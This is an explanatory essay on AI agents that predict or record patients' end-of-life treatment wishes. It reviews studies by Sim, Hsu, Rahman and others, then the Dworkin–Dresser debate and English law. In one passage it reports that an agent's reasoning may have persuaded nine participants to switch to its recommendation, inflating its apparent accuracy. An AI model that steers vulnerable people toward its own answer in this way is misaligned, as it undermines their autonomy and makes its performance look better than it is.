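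Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. The agent matched their first choices in 56 cases (75%). The table breaks down these results and compares them with a crude method that gives everyone the answer most of the 15 participants chose.

| Scenario | Wanted CPR | First choices the agent matched | First choices the majority's answer matched |
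|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden but treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Long dependency, move to a nursing home | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, relatives disagree | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| All five | 32 of 75 | 56 | 53 |

With everything the participants told it about themselves, the agent got three more answers right than a method that ignored this information. The numbers are tiny, and a real predictor would need a survey to learn the majority's answer. The agent did better where opinion was most divided, which is where a personal predictor ought to help. But it did worse for the bedbound patient, mostly because it recommended CPR to people who didn't want it.

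The nine changes of mind are a bigger problem for reading 86.7% as accuracy. The agent's reasoning may have helped people to reflect, as Sim and colleagues think, but it may also have persuaded them. An agent that persuades people will score well if researchers ask those people afterwards whether they agree with it.

Even perfect agreement would show little about proxy decisions, because everyone in the study could still choose for themselves. If the agent overlooked their family's feelings or the cost, they could correct it before the next scenario. After a stroke Alan couldn't do that, and nobody else could be sure the agent was wrong. The participants were also imagining being ill, and they considered one treatment in one sitting. Earp and colleagues suggest a better test that compares predictions with what people said shortly before they lost capacity and, if they recovered, with what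 they say afterwards. Even that test isn't perfect, since a serious illness can change what a person wants.

The participants' ideas about what such an agent should do are more informative than the score. Sim and colleagues sorted them into four roles:

- **Help with deciding.** The agent would draw out a person's values while the person still made the choice. Some participants wanted it to tell them how much pain they would be in or how long their savings would last, which nobody may be able to predict.
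- **Teaching.** It would let people rehearse hard situations. One woman said it had given her words for what she was feeling, and others wanted to use it to start a conversation with elderly parents.
- **Legal proxy.** It would defend a person's wishes against relatives or doctors. One participant trusted it more than relatives who would want her to live no matter what.
- **Proxy with human sign-off.** It would speak for the patient, but a doctor or relative would have to approve the decision.

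One man's mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. An agent is appealing as a legal proxy in such cases because it wouldn't panic. But another participant wanted CPR in most scenarios, though she knew it seldom works, so that her children would know they had tried. If the children later preferred to let her go in peace, an agent that insisted on CPR would defeat the purpose of her wish.

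Requiring a person's sign-off seems the safest of the roles that give the agent a voice, and it keeps someone answerable. But it is weakest for the patients who most need a proxy. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them, so a doctor who had never met them might have to sign, and could catch only obvious mistakes. Sim and colleagues favour a role between tool and proxy, in which the agent acts as an advocate, repeating and explaining the patient's recorded wishes to those who decide.

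In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), Sim and Choo add that people asked whether such a system would make their decision or the right decision. This is the choice between substituted judgement and best interests, and developers would have to make it before the agent produced any output.

### Helping people to say it in advance

Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people state their wishes while they still can. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website for this in Taiwan with doctors, nurses and social workers. One AI assistant interviews users about their values, another answers questions from material that doctors have checked, and a third goes through the consequences of each option before the user decides.

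Twelve people tried the site with and without the assistants, and 11 preferred it with them. They also wrote about four times as much with the assistants. One was ready to accept every treatment but refused them all after learning that CPR fails more often than it works. Another felt hurried into answering, and a third lost confidence after realising how little they had understood, though this may mean the site was working. The study didn't test whether anyone's recorded wishes were still the same a year later.

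In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea in an American emergency department, where doctors often have minutes to decide whether to use a ventilator. Their voice agent asked 55 patients five questions, such as what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time were short. The patients' average age was 74. Forty-nine finished, in about four and a half minutes on average, and felt nearly as well heard by the agent as by their doctors.

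When some seriously ill patients began to cry, the agent said "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid because they haven't had the patient's experience. It also once commented on a diagnosis, against its instructions. The team traced that error to a software fault and fixed it. Research staff stayed at the bedside throughout, a safeguard that patients would lose if a hospital left them alone with the agent.

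Earp and colleagues doubt that better planning tools will be enough. Decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write directives, and a review they cite found no evidence that advance planning changes treatment at the end of life. These problems are a fair reason to keep working on predictors, but they also weaken the case for them, because the best version of a P4 relies on people answering questions about treatment in advance.

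### Earlier wishes against present feelings

Predictors and directives both represent what the patient used to want, but his current feelings may conflict with those wishes. The best-known argument about this is between the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote *Paternalism*) and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses a medical student's account of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without keeping her place, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and seemed to the student to be one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

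Dworkin thinks that respecting Margo's autonomy requires following the document. People have experiential interests, in how their lives feel, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think good. Margo still enjoys her sandwiches, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the only such view is the one she formed when she was well. Dworkin admits that a community might have good reasons to treat her anyway, but he thinks this would still violate her autonomy.

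In her 1995 reply, *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take things as they come. She adds that people who sign advance directives often know little about what dementia is like. A competent patient who has refused treatment can change his mind when the illness arrives, but Margo, who has dementia, no longer can. Dresser would let doctors treat her for the sake of the life she now has.

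They disagree about whether a person who can't judge her life as a whole can still have the final say about it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later took a middle position, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they lose the ability to plan. On Jaworska's view, a woman who is upset at missing her daughter's visit is showing what matters to her, not just having a passing sensation.

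English law gives weight to both a patient's earlier decisions and his present feelings. An advance refusal that meets the legal requirements binds doctors, but it lapses if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Mental Capacity Act leaves open whether this includes things he does after losing capacity. Where there is no binding refusal, his present feelings can weigh heavily. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a man of 73 with a long-standing mental illness refused to have a badly infected leg amputated, though his doctors expected him to die without the operation. The judge found that he lacked capacity but did not authorise the operation, largely because of how strongly the man opposed it and what forcing it on him would do to him.

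A P4 would follow Dworkin's view by design, because it models the patient as they were when last competent. It would not account for Margo's present enjoyment of her life. Earp and colleagues, however, say doctors should ask about an incapacitated patient's present attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right. Software that detects pain from facial expressions might add evidence about patients who can't speak, but it couldn't determine how much their pain should count against wishes they wrote down ten years earlier.

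The weight given to a patient's feelings should probably depend on what they are about and what the patient would lose if they were followed. Suppose Alan, before his stroke, had said he would want radiotherapy if the cancer grew, and now he cries and struggles each time the staff bring him to the machine. The treatment harms him by causing this distress, and he can't console himself with the reason for it. If radiotherapy would add little to the years he has left, his distress is a good reason to stop. But if it would spare him months of pain from cancer in his bones, his earlier wish and his future comfort are both reasons to continue.

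Margo's case is harder, because her present feelings favour living and nothing about the treatment distresses her. Following her document would let a contented woman die of something curable because of instructions she wrote before she had ever been in this position, but ignoring it would mean that nobody could rely on such a document.

Alan could have made this easier by saying, while he was well, which should take priority if his instructions and his later feelings conflicted. Any of the planning tools could include that question. His wife would still have to work out what he was feeling. He might be afraid of the noise or of being left alone in the room, and music or a familiar voice over the intercom might be enough to calm him. If he kept struggling after she had tried everything, she would have better grounds for asking the doctors to stop.
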